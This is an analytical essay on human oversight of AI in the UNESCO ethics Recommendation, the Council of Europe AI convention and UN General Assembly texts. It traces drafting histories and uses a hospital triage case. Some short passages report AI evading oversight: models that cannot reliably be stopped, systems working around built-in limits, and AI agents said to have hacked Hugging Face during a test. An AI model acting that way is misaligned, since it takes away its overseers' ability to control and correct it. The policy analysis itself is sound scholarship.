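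Under paragraph 36, people may sometimes choose to rely on AI "for reasons of efficacy", but the decision to "cede control in limited contexts" remains theirs, and an AI system can never replace "ultimate human responsibility and accountability". The paragraph ends, "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems."

### A triage system in a hospital

Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses an AI system to assign each arriving patient a priority from one to five, based on pulse, blood pressure and described symptoms. A 54-year-old man arrives with back pain. He has a tear in the wall of his aorta, which can kill within hours and which staff can mistake for a strained muscle. The system gives him a four, a low priority, and he dies in the waiting room after three hours.

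Under paragraph 35, his family should be able to hold someone responsible for his death, whether the nurse, the hospital or the software supplier. The hospital can't blame the software alone. The word "existing" seems meant to prevent anyone from creating a new legal entity to take the blame. Under paragraph 68, states should not give AI systems legal personality. Paragraph 42 ties liability to each party's role, so the supplier might be liable for training data with too few such cases, and the hospital for leaving one nurse on duty.

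But being responsible for a decision afterwards is different from having made it. The hospital could let the software rank every patient, pay compensation for its mistakes and still comply with paragraph 35.

Public oversight can find errors that staff on the ward can't. The nurse sees one man with back pain, while a regulator with records from forty hospitals might notice that the system regularly gives low priority to patients with torn arteries. Under paragraph 62, states that acquire AI for health care, welfare or policing should have suitable authorities monitor its social and economic impact. This monitoring could save future patients, but it is too slow to help this man. The words "as appropriate" in paragraph 35 also let each state decide how much public oversight it needs.

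Paragraph 36 would let a hospital hand over some triage decisions to an AI system, such as the order in which doctors see patients with sprained ankles. It doesn't specify which humans choose to hand them over. If a health ministry bought the system for the whole country, neither nurses nor patients would have made that choice. Patients have a little more protection if a talking kiosk takes their details, because under paragraph 127 states should ensure that people can recognise an AI system that imitates a human, refuse to deal with it and ask for a person.

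It is harder to say whether triage is a life and death decision. For most patients it isn't, and nobody knows in advance who the exceptions are, since finding them is the purpose of triage. Paragraph 26 deals with this better than paragraph 36 because the word "may" extends it to decisions that could turn out to be matters of life and death. On a natural reading, a nurse should therefore have the final say on every ranking. The hospital could object that the paragraph applies only where decisions "are understood" to have such an impact, and that the hospital had understood the software as a way of managing a queue. Paragraph 123(e), on health care, calls for humans "always" to take the final decision on diagnosis and treatment, but a place in a queue is arguably neither.

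Paragraphs 26 and 36 also differ on exceptions. Paragraph 26 has none, while "as a rule" in paragraph 36 implies that there are some. An implanted defibrillator is a good candidate, whether or not its software counts as AI. It detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock within seconds, before a doctor could approve it, and the patient ceded that decision by agreeing to the implant. Under paragraph 140, the Recommendation is to be read as a whole, so perhaps the most sensible reading is that a person decides unless waiting for one would defeat the purpose. But the text doesn't limit the exceptions to emergencies, so a hospital that was merely short of staff could try to claim one.

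### From the experts' draft to the adopted text

UNESCO's director-general appointed 24 independent experts in March 2020 to prepare the text. They wrote a version in six weeks, put it out for consultation and received more than 50,000 comments. That September they finished a revised version, the *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which then went to governments.

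| Passage | First draft, September 2020 | Adopted text, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| When a human makes the final decision, 26 | "scenarios that involve life and death decisions" | Also where the impact is "irreversible or difficult to reverse" |
| Uses to avoid, 26 | None named | "social scoring or mass surveillance purposes" |
| Responsibility, 35 | "It must always be possible" to attribute it | "Member States should ensure that it is always possible" |
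| Public oversight, 35 | "public oversight" | "inclusive public oversight" |
| Reliance on AI, 36 | Humans "would have to rely" on it | Humans "would choose to rely" on it |
| Ceding life and death decisions, 36 | Nothing | Not "as a rule" |
| Diagnosis and treatment, 121(e), later 123(e) | Final decision "taken by humans" | Final decision "taken always by humans" |

Nearly all of these changes strengthened the human role. The addition of irreversible decisions has the widest reach. It brings in decisions that can ruin a life without ending it, such as deporting someone or taking a child from its parents. The benefits refusal in the earlier example would probably not count as irreversible, because the office can reverse it on appeal, but it might if the claimant had lost her home in the meantime.

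The adopted sentence in paragraph 35 makes governments responsible for ensuring that attribution is possible, which the September sentence didn't assign to anyone, so the change from "must" to "should" is not simply a retreat. Paragraph 68 also still uses "must", stating that ultimate responsibility "must always lie with natural or legal persons".

The change in paragraph 36 is harder to welcome. In the experts' version from spring 2020, people have to share control with AI. In the September draft they have to rely on it, and in the adopted text they choose to rely on it. A night nurse with sixty people in the waiting room may have no real choice, and the earlier wording at least allowed for this.

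UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) describes how governments worked on the text. Forty-eight member states sent written comments, which UNESCO's staff incorporated in early 2021. Delegates then spent twelve days reviewing paragraphs 26 to 134, with more than 300 amendments to consider. The rapporteur doesn't record who asked for the changes to paragraphs 26, 35 and 36. By 25 June 2021, UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021) contained all three in the form that the General Conference adopted five months later.

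The rapporteur records a disagreement over legal personality for AI systems. Most governments wanted to keep the rule against it to protect human oversight and determination. Japan replied that there was no international consensus on the question and that states shouldn't rule out discussing it. The rule stayed in, and Japan's comment was included in the record.

### Readiness assessments, impact assessments and reports

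UNESCO promised in the Recommendation to develop two tools. The Readiness Assessment Methodology is meant to show how prepared a country is to apply the Recommendation, based on factors including its laws, schools, infrastructure and technical capacity. The ethical impact assessment covers a particular AI system and whom it might harm.

UNESCO's social sciences directorate has worked with "nearly 60 countries" on readiness assessments, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). That is less than a third of UNESCO's members. Most of these countries are in Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America, so the countries where companies build the most capable systems are largely absent. The work consists of a baseline diagnosis and a draft plan of action. A country can therefore be counted without having any rule that a doctor, judge or official must make the final decision.

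The triage system would undergo an ethical impact assessment before the hospital switched it on. Under paragraph 51, developers should test a system before release if it might threaten human rights, in real-world conditions if needed. Under paragraph 53, the assessment should include outside review and set up oversight mechanisms, "including auditability, traceability and explainability". These three properties of the software and its records would help an investigator find out why the man with back pain got a four, but an assessor could confirm all three without asking how many patients the nurse had to check that night.

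The Recommendation's chapter on monitoring adds little to the reports that members must already submit to UNESCO under its constitution. States should evaluate their AI policies "according to their specific conditions", using indicators that "should be developed". The chapter sets no indicator for human oversight, so governments can largely decide what to report about it, if anything.

The experts' September 2020 draft was more demanding. It would have had UNESCO publish "a comparative index" of AI ethics policies, letting outsiders see which countries were behind. The adopted text omits the index. According to the rapporteur, Russia still thought the chapter went too far, arguing that evaluation was not UNESCO's job and that the two tools should be available only on request. Other governments answered that the text already limited UNESCO's help to "interested Member States". Russia also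 got the words "on a voluntary basis" added to the clause recommending that states apply the text, although several delegations thought the point was obvious.

### Vague words, no enforcement and the overseer's competence

Global Partners Digital (GPD), a human rights organisation, complained during the 2020 consultation about subjective terms "with no clear international definition", such as "fairness" and "moral values". Fairness is still one of the ten principles. The same complaint applies to "final human determination", which paragraph 26 doesn't define. The term covers a consultant who examines a patient for twenty minutes and then overrules the software, but it also seems to cover a clerk who clicks "accept".

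Loose terms allowed governments with very different legal systems to agree, and each government can fill in the details. ITU treats concepts that are open to interpretation as compatible with a "valuable ethical framework". GPD (2021) was also more positive about the final text, finding that it made human rights more central than the earlier drafts had. That reduces the vagueness somewhat, because human rights are backed by treaties and court decisions and "moral values" are not, but it doesn't settle what the clerk has to do before clicking.

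The Recommendation also has no means of enforcement. The dead man's family could not take a complaint about paragraph 26 to UNESCO and get a ruling. The Recommendation has even less power over the software company, because it offers private companies only "ethical guidance", as Golpayegani and colleagues note. Before the final negotiations, GPD's *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021) argued that the process still mattered, partly because there was no global treaty on AI and no prospect of one.

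The negotiations suggest another reply, that governments accepted stronger wording because it didn't bind them. When Russia and Iran asked for a reference to domestic legislation in the paragraph on open data, a large majority refused, pointing out that the text was non-binding and that delegations had agreed not to weaken it. They used much the same argument to keep firm language about the role of businesses. If paragraph 26 had been part of a treaty, delegates at such a meeting might well have added more exceptions to it. But a strong, non-binding sentence may help patients less than a weaker one that a court can apply.

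The most serious objection to a final human decision is the one about competence. Paragraphs 26, 35 and 36 require nothing that would help overseers catch a machine's errors. They don't mention training or time, or whether a nurse who overrules the software has to justify herself to a manager. If she agrees with the system every time because she can't do otherwise, the hospital has met the requirement for a human determination, but the patient is no safer. He may even be worse off than if no nurse were involved, since the hospital can now blame her.

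Other parts of the Recommendation partly address this problem. Paragraph 38 says people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and put their case to a designated member of staff "able to review and correct the decision". The September 2020 draft had no such provision. "Able" can reasonably mean that the staff member both understands the decision and has the authority to change it. Paragraph 123(b) would include health professionals in the development team, where a nurse could warn that back pain is sometimes a sign of a more serious condition. But an appeal can't help a patient who has died as a result of the decision, and advice during development doesn't provide a second nurse on the night shift.

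### The United States leaves UNESCO

On 22 July 2025 the United States announced that it would leave UNESCO for the third time (Brookings, *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO*, 2025). It had left in 2018 and returned in July 2023 (Particle.news, *United States Announces Third UNESCO Withdrawal With Departure Slated for December 2026*, 2025). Under Article II(6) of UNESCO's constitution, the country remains a full member until the withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026 (U.S. State Department, *The United States Withdraws from the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural*, 2025). In the announcement, the department objected to UNESCO's admission of Palestine as a member and to its focus on the UN's development goals, but did not mention AI.

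The departure changes little about the Recommendation's legal position. The United States was not a member in November 2021 and had attended the negotiations only as an observer, so it took no part in adopting the text. The ITU writes that the Recommendation "commits" all 194 member states, presumably including the United States, which joined two years after the other 193 adopted it.

The practical loss from the US departure from UNESCO will be mainly in follow-up, because many of the largest AI developers are American and UNESCO has yet to settle how to measure human oversight. From January 2027, the United States will have no vote on the measures UNESCO chooses and no duty to report against them. American hospitals and agencies can still use the Recommendation, since it is voluntary even for members.

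## Human oversight in the Council of Europe Framework Convention

No article of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI requires a person to oversee an AI system or review its decisions. The convention is a treaty, whereas the UNESCO text that includes "final human determination" is not binding. The Council's 46 member states negotiated the convention with the European Union and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada and Japan. In *Is there a human oversight requirement in the AI Framework Convention?*, the international lawyer Daniele Amoroso (2025) concedes that the answer from the text alone is "a plain and resounding" no, but argues that the duty may exist anyway because human rights law requires it.

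### Oversight by authorities and oversight by people

The "oversight requirements" in Article 8 concern the supervision of AI in general. The explanatory report's examples include audits, certification schemes, data protection authorities, technical standards and education programmes. Human oversight in Amoroso's sense, by contrast, means that a person reviews, approves or overrules a system's individual outputs.

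Suppose a benefits office pays an auditor to test each year whether its software refuses disabled people more often than others, and to publish the result. That is oversight under Article 8, even if nobody looks at an individual claimant's file. A caseworker who reads a claimant's file before a refusal goes out is exercising human oversight, and could do so even in a country with no AI regulator.

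Article 26 requires each party to have one or more independent bodies that oversee compliance with the treaty. Such a body might check whether the government has given claimants a way to complain, but it would not have to decide whether the software was right about an individual claimant.

The French heading of Article 8 is "Transparence et contrôle" (Council of Europe, 2024). *Contrôle* usually means checking or inspection, though an English reader could mistake it for a promise of human control. The French and English texts are equally authentic, and Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that their terms have the same meaning, so the French doesn't turn oversight into a power to stop a system.

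### How the right to human review disappeared

One Council of Europe committee did the preparatory work for the Framework Convention in 2020 and 2021, and a second negotiated it from 2022. *Human oversight as a procedural safeguard* (Amoroso, 2026) traces human oversight through both committees' documents.

| Date | Document | Provision on human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Feasibility study | "Sufficient human control and oversight", as a principle that the law did not yet expressly protect |
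| December 2021 | Proposed elements of a treaty | In the public sector, a mandatory right to human review and a duty on authorities to provide it |
| June 2022 | Zero draft, Article 7 | A right to human review of decisions affecting people's rights; where appropriate, the option of dealing with a person |
| January 2023 | Revised zero draft, Article 20 | Similar provisions |
| July 2023 | Consolidated working draft, Article 14 | Only the option of dealing with a person |
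| December 2023 | Draft after the second reading, Article 15 | Only an acknowledgement of the importance of human review |
| May 2024 | Adopted text, Article 15 | None |

The largest loss was the right to human review, which was removed in July 2023. The December wording would have given a claimant nothing to enforce, because it only introduced a general duty to provide procedural safeguards.

Amoroso describes that wording as bracketed, meaning that negotiators had not agreed on it. In the draft published by the Council of Europe (2023), only the last word of "Recognising the importance of human review / [oversight]" is in brackets. "Human review" therefore seems to have been closer to agreement than he suggests, although governments had reserved their position on the whole draft. One of three options for the preamble also mentioned "human agency and oversight", a phrase the OECD adopted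 a few months later. Neither passage remained after the final reading.

Other parts of the Council of Europe objected. In March 2024 its Commissioner for Human Rights called for an explicit safeguard of the right to human review. In April its Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, unanimously urged ministers to put human review back into Article 15. Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May without making that change.

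The drafting group met behind closed doors, which was unusual for the Council of Europe, so nobody outside the talks can say for certain who wanted the right removed. Amoroso cites press reports that the United States opposed any binding language on human involvement in AI decisions. He also cites critics who say the Europeans accepted a weaker text in exchange for signatures from the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. All four signed, which fits that account. But the evidence is second-hand, and other governments may have been content to let the United States object on their behalf.

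### What the explanatory report kept

The drafters moved human oversight into their commentary on Article 15. When an AI system makes or substantially informs a decision affecting human rights, procedural guarantees "should, for instance, include human oversight", with a person reviewing the decision before or after it takes effect. Where appropriate, the system should have built-in constraints that it cannot override, and it should respond to its operator. The people overseeing it should have "the necessary competence, training and authority".

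This description of good oversight is better than UNESCO's paragraphs on human determination, which don't mention training. It also covers systems that might work around their own limits, which the OECD's shutdown clause doesn't. But it doesn't mention time, so a well-trained caseworker with three hundred refusals on her screen could still meet it. Amoroso points out that time pressure, deference to superiors and the tracking of staff errors can discourage people from overruling a machine. He finds nothing about these organisational factors in the explanatory report or in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.

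The commentary's wording is almost identical to recital 73 of the AI Act. According to Amoroso, this is because the two negotiations overlapped and the European Commission, which took part in both, wanted to keep the treaty close to EU law. Unlike the recital, which explains a binding article on human oversight, the commentary explains an article that doesn't mention it.

Human oversight appears once more, in the commentary on Article 8, where parties "are encouraged" to include it among their oversight mechanisms. A footnote links it to human determination and human agency.

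### The articles that could require it

Article 7 requires parties to have measures "to respect human dignity and individual autonomy". According to the explanatory report, autonomy requires that people "have control over the use and impact" of AI in their lives. Taken literally, that would let a claimant insist that a person, rather than software, assess her case. But Article 7 belongs to a chapter of principles that the drafters deliberately kept general, and Article 6 lets each state apply them in a way that suits its legal system. A government could argue that it respects her autonomy by telling her about the software.

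Article 14, on remedies, is more useful to her in practice. She should get enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or substantially informed, and have "an effective possibility" of complaining to a competent authority. If she learns that the late form caused the refusal, she can tell an ombudsman that she was in hospital. The ombudsman would presumably be a person, though the article doesn't require this. But by then she may have gone months without money. The duty to provide remedies also applies only as far as a state's other international obligations already require them.

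Article 15 is the provision most likely to contain a duty of human oversight. Where an AI system "significantly impacts upon the enjoyment of human rights", parties must ensure that the people affected have "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights". That wording could easily cover a right to human review. But the guarantees have to be "in accordance with the applicable international and domestic law", and the explanatory report describes the duty as keeping existing guarantees available and effective. On this reading, an office that adopts an AI system must keep any appeal to an official that national law already gives claimants, but Article 15 doesn't create a right to such an appeal where none existed.

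The second paragraph of Article 15 covers telling people that they are dealing with a machine. The negotiators dropped the option of dealing with a person, though that option would have been more useful to someone whose case the system can't handle.

Article 16 requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems, including monitoring and, where appropriate, testing before first use. Human review is one way to mitigate a risk, but a state could choose others, such as stricter testing.

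The same article requires states to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI. The December 2023 draft would have required them to "put in place mechanisms for a moratorium or ban", though the whole article was still in brackets. Under the adopted text, a government might conclude that software should not decide whether to take a child from its parents unless a person can check the decision. It might also assess the need for a ban and not impose one. The drafters wanted states to reserve bans for unacceptable risks and to review them regularly, so that they could lift a ban if, for instance, someone found a way to reduce the risk.

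### The weight of the explanatory report

The only clear reference to human review is in the commentary, so Amoroso first asks how much weight the commentary has in interpreting the treaty. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, courts must read a treaty's words in their context, which can include documents outside the treaty. Such a document can be an agreement that all the parties made in connection with concluding the treaty, or an instrument that some parties made and the others accepted as related to the treaty.

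Leading commentators have put explanatory reports in this category, especially when government experts wrote them and no state objected. Both seem to be true here. A court would then have to consider the passage on human oversight from the start, not only if Article 15 turned out to be unclear.

Amoroso rejects this view because the report opens with a disclaimer that it is not "an instrument providing an authoritative interpretation". He contrasts it with the explanatory report to the 2018 protocol that updated the Council of Europe's data protection convention. The Committee of Ministers expressly endorsed that earlier report, so it counted as context.

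Amoroso concludes that the AI report is a supplementary means of interpretation under Article 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which courts can use to confirm a meaning or to settle an unclear one. Article 15 is vague enough for courts to use the report to settle its meaning. But because the drafters wrote "should", he accepts that human oversight is their preferred way of carrying out Article 15, not a compulsory one.

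Moving the report from Article 32 to Article 31 would make little difference to the result, because it would not change "should" to "shall". His use of the disclaimer is still debatable, since a document can be part of a treaty's context without being an authoritative interpretation of it. The Council of Europe attached much the same disclaimer to its report on the 2001 cybercrime convention.

The drafting history is a bigger obstacle to finding a duty in the treaty. Article 32 also covers a treaty's preparatory work, and a government accused of denying human review would point out that the negotiators removed a right to it from the draft. It could add that ministers declined to restore the right when the Assembly asked. Amoroso instead infers that the drafters saw human oversight as the main safeguard, because they kept returning to it and it is the only example in their commentary on Article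 15. Both readings can be correct, since the negotiators may have thought human review the best protection available and still refused to make it an obligation.

### Human oversight as a positive obligation

Amoroso therefore turns from the treaty's wording to the human rights law behind it. Under that law, states have positive obligations, which are duties to take active steps to protect people's rights as well as to refrain from violating them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

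1. States must regulate activities that foreseeably endanger human rights.
2. AI systems that make or shape decisions about people are such an activity.
3. A person in the decision process can prevent or reduce most of the resulting harm.
4. No technical safeguard can take that person's place.
5. States must therefore require human oversight of these systems.

The first premise rests on the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, which has held that states must have effective rules to minimise foreseeable risks. That case law developed from cases about dangerous industries and environmental hazards. Extending it to a benefits office is reasonable, but Amoroso cites no judgment in which the court has done so. States can also usually choose their methods. The explanatory report describes a state's duty to bring its law into line with human rights as "an obligation of result and not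 an obligation of means".

The second premise is hard to dispute. AI systems produce false statements, misinterpret context and can make serious errors when someone slightly changes their input, and even their developers can't always explain these failures.

The third argument is less secure. Amoroso acknowledges that people are often biased or tired, but argues that they fail differently from machines and so can catch a machine's mistakes. By his own conditions for effective oversight, this depends heavily on the workplace. The reviewer needs the power to change a decision, an understanding of how the system fails, a display that explains the result and a manager who doesn't punish disagreement. Without these, she may approve whatever the software produces. The argument therefore supports a duty to provide good oversight, which is harder for a court to define than a duty to include a person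 in the process.

Amoroso's conclusion depends most on the fourth premise, because if other safeguards work as well, human oversight is only one option. He bases this premise on a "semantic gap", meaning that AI systems find statistical patterns but do not understand what their inputs mean or what their decisions will do to people. It is disputed whether this is true of the most capable systems. Even if it is, a checking program can be useful without understanding hardship. A simple program that held back every refusal where the claimant had recently been in hospital might catch more mistakes than a tired caseworker. This would have to be measured, and the answer may differ between disability benefits and asylum claims. Amoroso also says only that human oversight is irreplaceable "at present", so the duty could lapse as technical safeguards improve.

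He connects the duty to the treaty by citing the requirement in Article 16 that adverse impacts be "adequately addressed". He attributes this to the second paragraph, but it is in the third, which only requires parties to have measures that "seek to ensure" this result, so it is a weaker basis for the duty than his quotation implies.

The drafters also wrote that they did not intend any provision to create new human rights obligations. If Amoroso is right, the duty comes mainly from older treaties, and European states already have it whether or not they ratify the Convention. But the United States, Canada and Japan are not subject to the European Court of Human Rights. Amoroso finds similar views among other human rights bodies, but he gives less detail about them.

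His argument is most convincing where a mistake would be grave and hard to reverse, and no other safeguard would work in time. A court could require a person to approve the removal of a child without requiring the same for every refused travel refund.

### Private companies, national security and defence

The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, so it would cover a contractor running benefits software for a government agency. For other companies, Article 3 requires a state only to "address risks and impacts" in line with the treaty's purpose. The state can apply the treaty's main obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies.

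The Dutch government's treaty database lists three declarations in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway will apply the obligations to private companies, and the EU will apply them through the AI Act. Ukraine has chosen other measures but has not specified them. If a bank's software refused someone a mortgage in Norway, she could rely on the safeguards in Article 15 if the refusal affected her human rights significantly enough, whereas in Ukraine her position would depend on what the government eventually did.

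States don't have to apply the treaty to AI activities that protect their national security. Three of the four options in the December 2023 draft limited this exemption to "essential" security interests and allowed it only "if" the activities complied with international law. The adopted text omits "essential" and replaces the condition with an "understanding" that the activities comply. A government could therefore more easily exempt a system that scores travellers as possible security threats. The treaty covers AI used in ordinary police work unless national security is at stake.

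The Convention excludes national defence entirely. The wording comes from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which puts defence outside the organisation's remit, so the Convention was never likely to include rules on autonomous weapons.

The treaty also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would therefore probably not cover a developer that found it couldn't reliably stop a model in its own laboratory. Once the model was released, the treaty would in principle cover its design as well.

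### Signatures, ratifications and entry into force

The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 and gained ten signatories that day, including the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States. By 23 October 2026 it had 21, according to Overheid.nl. Fifteen are Council of Europe members, five are non-member states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay), and the other is the EU. Albania was the most recent to sign, in June 2026.

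So far only the EU has ratified the convention, in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty needs four more ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a Council member, and none of its 27 states has signed separately, so those three would have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

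The treaty was therefore not in force in December 2026. It cannot enter into force until at least three months after the fifth ratification, so even four more ratifications on the day after the October count would not have brought it into force before 1 February 2027.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, suggests that some of the delay is routine, since ratifying can require a parliamentary vote, legal checks and new domestic rules. It also cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the treaty "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but for now works mainly as a signal. Governments that sign can present themselves as supporters of human rights in AI without having to change much at home.

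Another possible reason for hesitation, according to Portfolio, is the Conference of the Parties, a body of member governments that would interpret the treaty and monitor how states carry it out. Article 23 allows it to recommend interpretations, for example that "effective procedural guarantees" include human review. Such a recommendation would not be binding, but the drafters expected parties to take it into account in good faith. If all the parties agreed on that reading, Article 31 of the Vienna Convention would also require interpreters to consider their agreement. The right that negotiators dropped in 2023 could return in this way without an amendment, but the Conference cannot begin work until the treaty is in force.

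## Human oversight in UN General Assembly resolutions and the Global Digital Compact

In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The resolution, led by the United States, encourages all member states to promote the review of automated decisions. Two months later, the Council of Europe adopted a treaty with no right to human review. By August 2025, three more UN texts on civil AI had followed: a resolution led by China, the Global Digital Compact, and a resolution that set up a scientific panel and an annual dialogue. All four UN texts are soft law. None of them contains the words "human control" or mentions loss of control, and they differ considerably in how much they emphasize "human oversight".

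| Text | Where human oversight appears | Governing verb |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | Operative text, 6(k) | Encourages |
| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | Nowhere | None |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Introduction, 3; principles, 8(i); commitments, 55(d) | Recognise; will advance; will promote |
| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Operative text, 4(f), as a topic for the Dialogue | To discuss |

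### Review and redress in resolution 78/265

In *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024), the draft that the United States tabled, the Assembly encourages states, "where appropriate" and in line with their national priorities, to promote trustworthy AI through a list of 17 measures. The eleventh is "promoting human oversight", which a government can do through publicity alone.

The clause then gives three examples of oversight: the review of automated decisions, "human decision-making alternatives" where appropriate and relevant, and "effective redress and accountability" for people harmed by a decision. An "or" joins them, so one is enough. In the benefits office, an official could reread the refusal, the woman could ask for a caseworker to decide her claim from the start, or she could get her money back afterwards. Redress is not really oversight, because it doesn't require anyone to look at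 the system. An office would seem to satisfy the clause if it compensated every claimant who complained but never examined why the software kept refusing them.

It is also unclear whom the clause protects. It covers systems that make or support decisions "impacting end-users", and in software the end-user is the person operating the program, here the caseworker. The drafters presumably also meant to include the claimant, since they go on to mention people "adversely impacted", but they defined neither term.

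The wording probably came from the United States. The White House's non-binding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published in 2022, has headings on human alternatives to automated systems and on "notice and explanation", which the same clause recommends. At about the same time, according to press reports, the United States opposed binding language on human involvement in the Council of Europe talks. The two positions are compatible if the United States objected to the obligation and not to human review itself.

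In paragraph 5 the Assembly uses a stronger verb and "calls upon" states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot be run without breaking international human rights law, or whose risks to human rights are "undue". None of the other three texts comes as close to a shutdown clause. This paragraph asks states to stop using certain systems, whereas the OECD's clause is about having a way to stop a system. But the first condition is hard to meet, because a ministry can nearly always argue that its software would comply after a few changes. The paragraph also covers only use, so it would not apply to a developer training a system nobody could stop.

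When the American representative introduced the resolution, she noted the many existential challenges that AI poses, according to UN Press. The preamble lists more modest risks: slower development, discrimination, breaches of privacy, accidents and malicious actors. The drafters seem to have drawn on the Bletchley Declaration, since paragraph 6(n) encourages organisations to share information to "identify, understand and act", including on advanced AI systems, and the quoted words are very nearly Bletchley's. They left out Bletchley's "issues of control", perhaps because the Assembly built the resolution around the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, a set of targets for 2030 on matters such as poverty, health and education.

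### China's resolution on access to AI

Resolution 78/311, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), does not address human oversight. Its preamble repeats much of the American resolution's description of trustworthy AI, including the word "human-centric". The operative paragraphs are about money, training, technology transfer and internet connections for poorer countries. According to JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024), China's representative argued that developing countries were not getting the full benefits of AI.

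This does not show that China opposes human oversight, because the resolution is about access and China had let the American text pass three months earlier.

Access can also affect control. Suppose a welfare ministry rents its benefits software from a foreign company. It can have an official review every refusal, but if nobody in the country can adjust the model or run a substitute, the ministry's only real power over the system is to cancel the contract. The joint laboratories and technical training that the resolution encourages could reduce that dependence. The resolution doesn't make this argument, but its preamble comes close by including "decommissioning" among the activities in which states should have equal opportunities.

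### How the Compact gained oversight and lost early warning

The Global Digital Compact covers internet access, data and online safety as well as AI. World leaders adopted it on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the longer Pact for the Future. Negotiators worked through several published drafts, beginning with a "zero draft" that April. The United Nations issued a first revision in May and a second in June.

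| Subject | April draft | May draft | June draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Nothing on oversight | "put humans and their development at the centre" | "ensure human oversight of technology" | Human oversight |
| Principles | "human-centric" technology | Adds "effective human oversight" | As in May | Extends it to the whole life cycle |
| Commitments on AI | Nothing on oversight | Nothing on oversight | "robust human oversight of AI systems" | As in June |
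| UN role in governing AI | "central" | "vital" | "critical" | "important" |
| Scientific panel | Six-monthly reports, early warning | Reports at no set interval | Annual reports | Assessments at no set interval |
| Annual meeting | Experts, including AI safety institutes | Officials responsible for AI safety | Member states | Governments and all stakeholders |

Mentions of human oversight rose from none to three in under three months. The commitment in paragraph 55(d) is the firmest of the three because it follows "We will", but it commits governments only to "promote" oversight. The Compact is also vaguer than the American resolution about what oversight involves, because it gives no examples.

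The third revision, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3 silence procedure* (2024), broadened the principle in paragraph 8(i) by adding a list of 11 stages, from "pre-design" to "decommissioning". The same list appears in both 2024 resolutions. A developer who took the principle seriously would have people oversee a system during testing, which is a good time to find out whether it accepts correction, and again when engineers took it out of service.

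Meanwhile, the drafters removed the parts that could have shown governments where oversight was failing. Under the April text, the panel would have issued early warnings "as necessary". The annual meeting would have included national AI safety institutes, which test advanced models for dangerous behaviour. It would also have promoted standards developed through the AI safety summits, connecting the Assembly to the only intergovernmental meetings that had discussed loss of control. The May draft still included a group of safety officials and a panel that worked on "mitigation measures", but both were gone by June.

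The drafts don't show who asked for these cuts. Perhaps governments that weren't invited to Bletchley saw no reason to promote standards they had no part in writing. The weakening of the UN's own role is easier to understand. The first of the four adjectives to be removed was "central", the only one that implies other forums would come second.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created both bodies in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). In the Compact, governments had said they would promote robust human oversight. The resolution, which carries out the Compact, lists "robust human oversight" as one of seven subjects for a "platform to discuss" AI governance. The commitment in the Compact still stands, but neither body is assigned to check whether governments keep it.

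The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country or employer. They write one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The UN's climate science panel works under a similar rule. The AI Panel could therefore report that engineers can't reliably shut down a certain kind of system, which in practice would come close to a recommendation, but it couldn't recommend a ban on building one.

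Governments also excluded military AI from the Panel's work and widened the exclusion as they negotiated. The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) only described the Compact as belonging to the "non-military domain". The third added a sentence, taken almost word for word from China's resolution, under which the text "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. The fourth, of 17 July 2025, extended the restriction to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and the Assembly adopted that version. The Panel therefore can't study whether soldiers control an autonomous weapon. Many AI models have both civil and military customers, and it is less clear whether the Panel could examine a defence ministry's use of a model that hospitals also use.

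According to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), the Panel warned on 21 September 2026 that current safeguards were "unravelling". That summer, AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test run by OpenAI. That incident is much closer to loss of control than anything in the Assembly's four texts. But Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for licensing of AI companies and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities. He also quotes only one word of the Panel's warning, which conveys its alarm but not which safeguards it meant.

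The UN formally launched the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York on 25 September 2025, according to IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance*. The General Assembly scheduled the first full meeting for July 2026 in Geneva, alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit, and the second for 2027 in New York. Each can last up to two days. Each meeting results in a summary by its two co-chairs. Governments don't have to approve the summary, so any statement about human control in the Geneva summary could not commit them.

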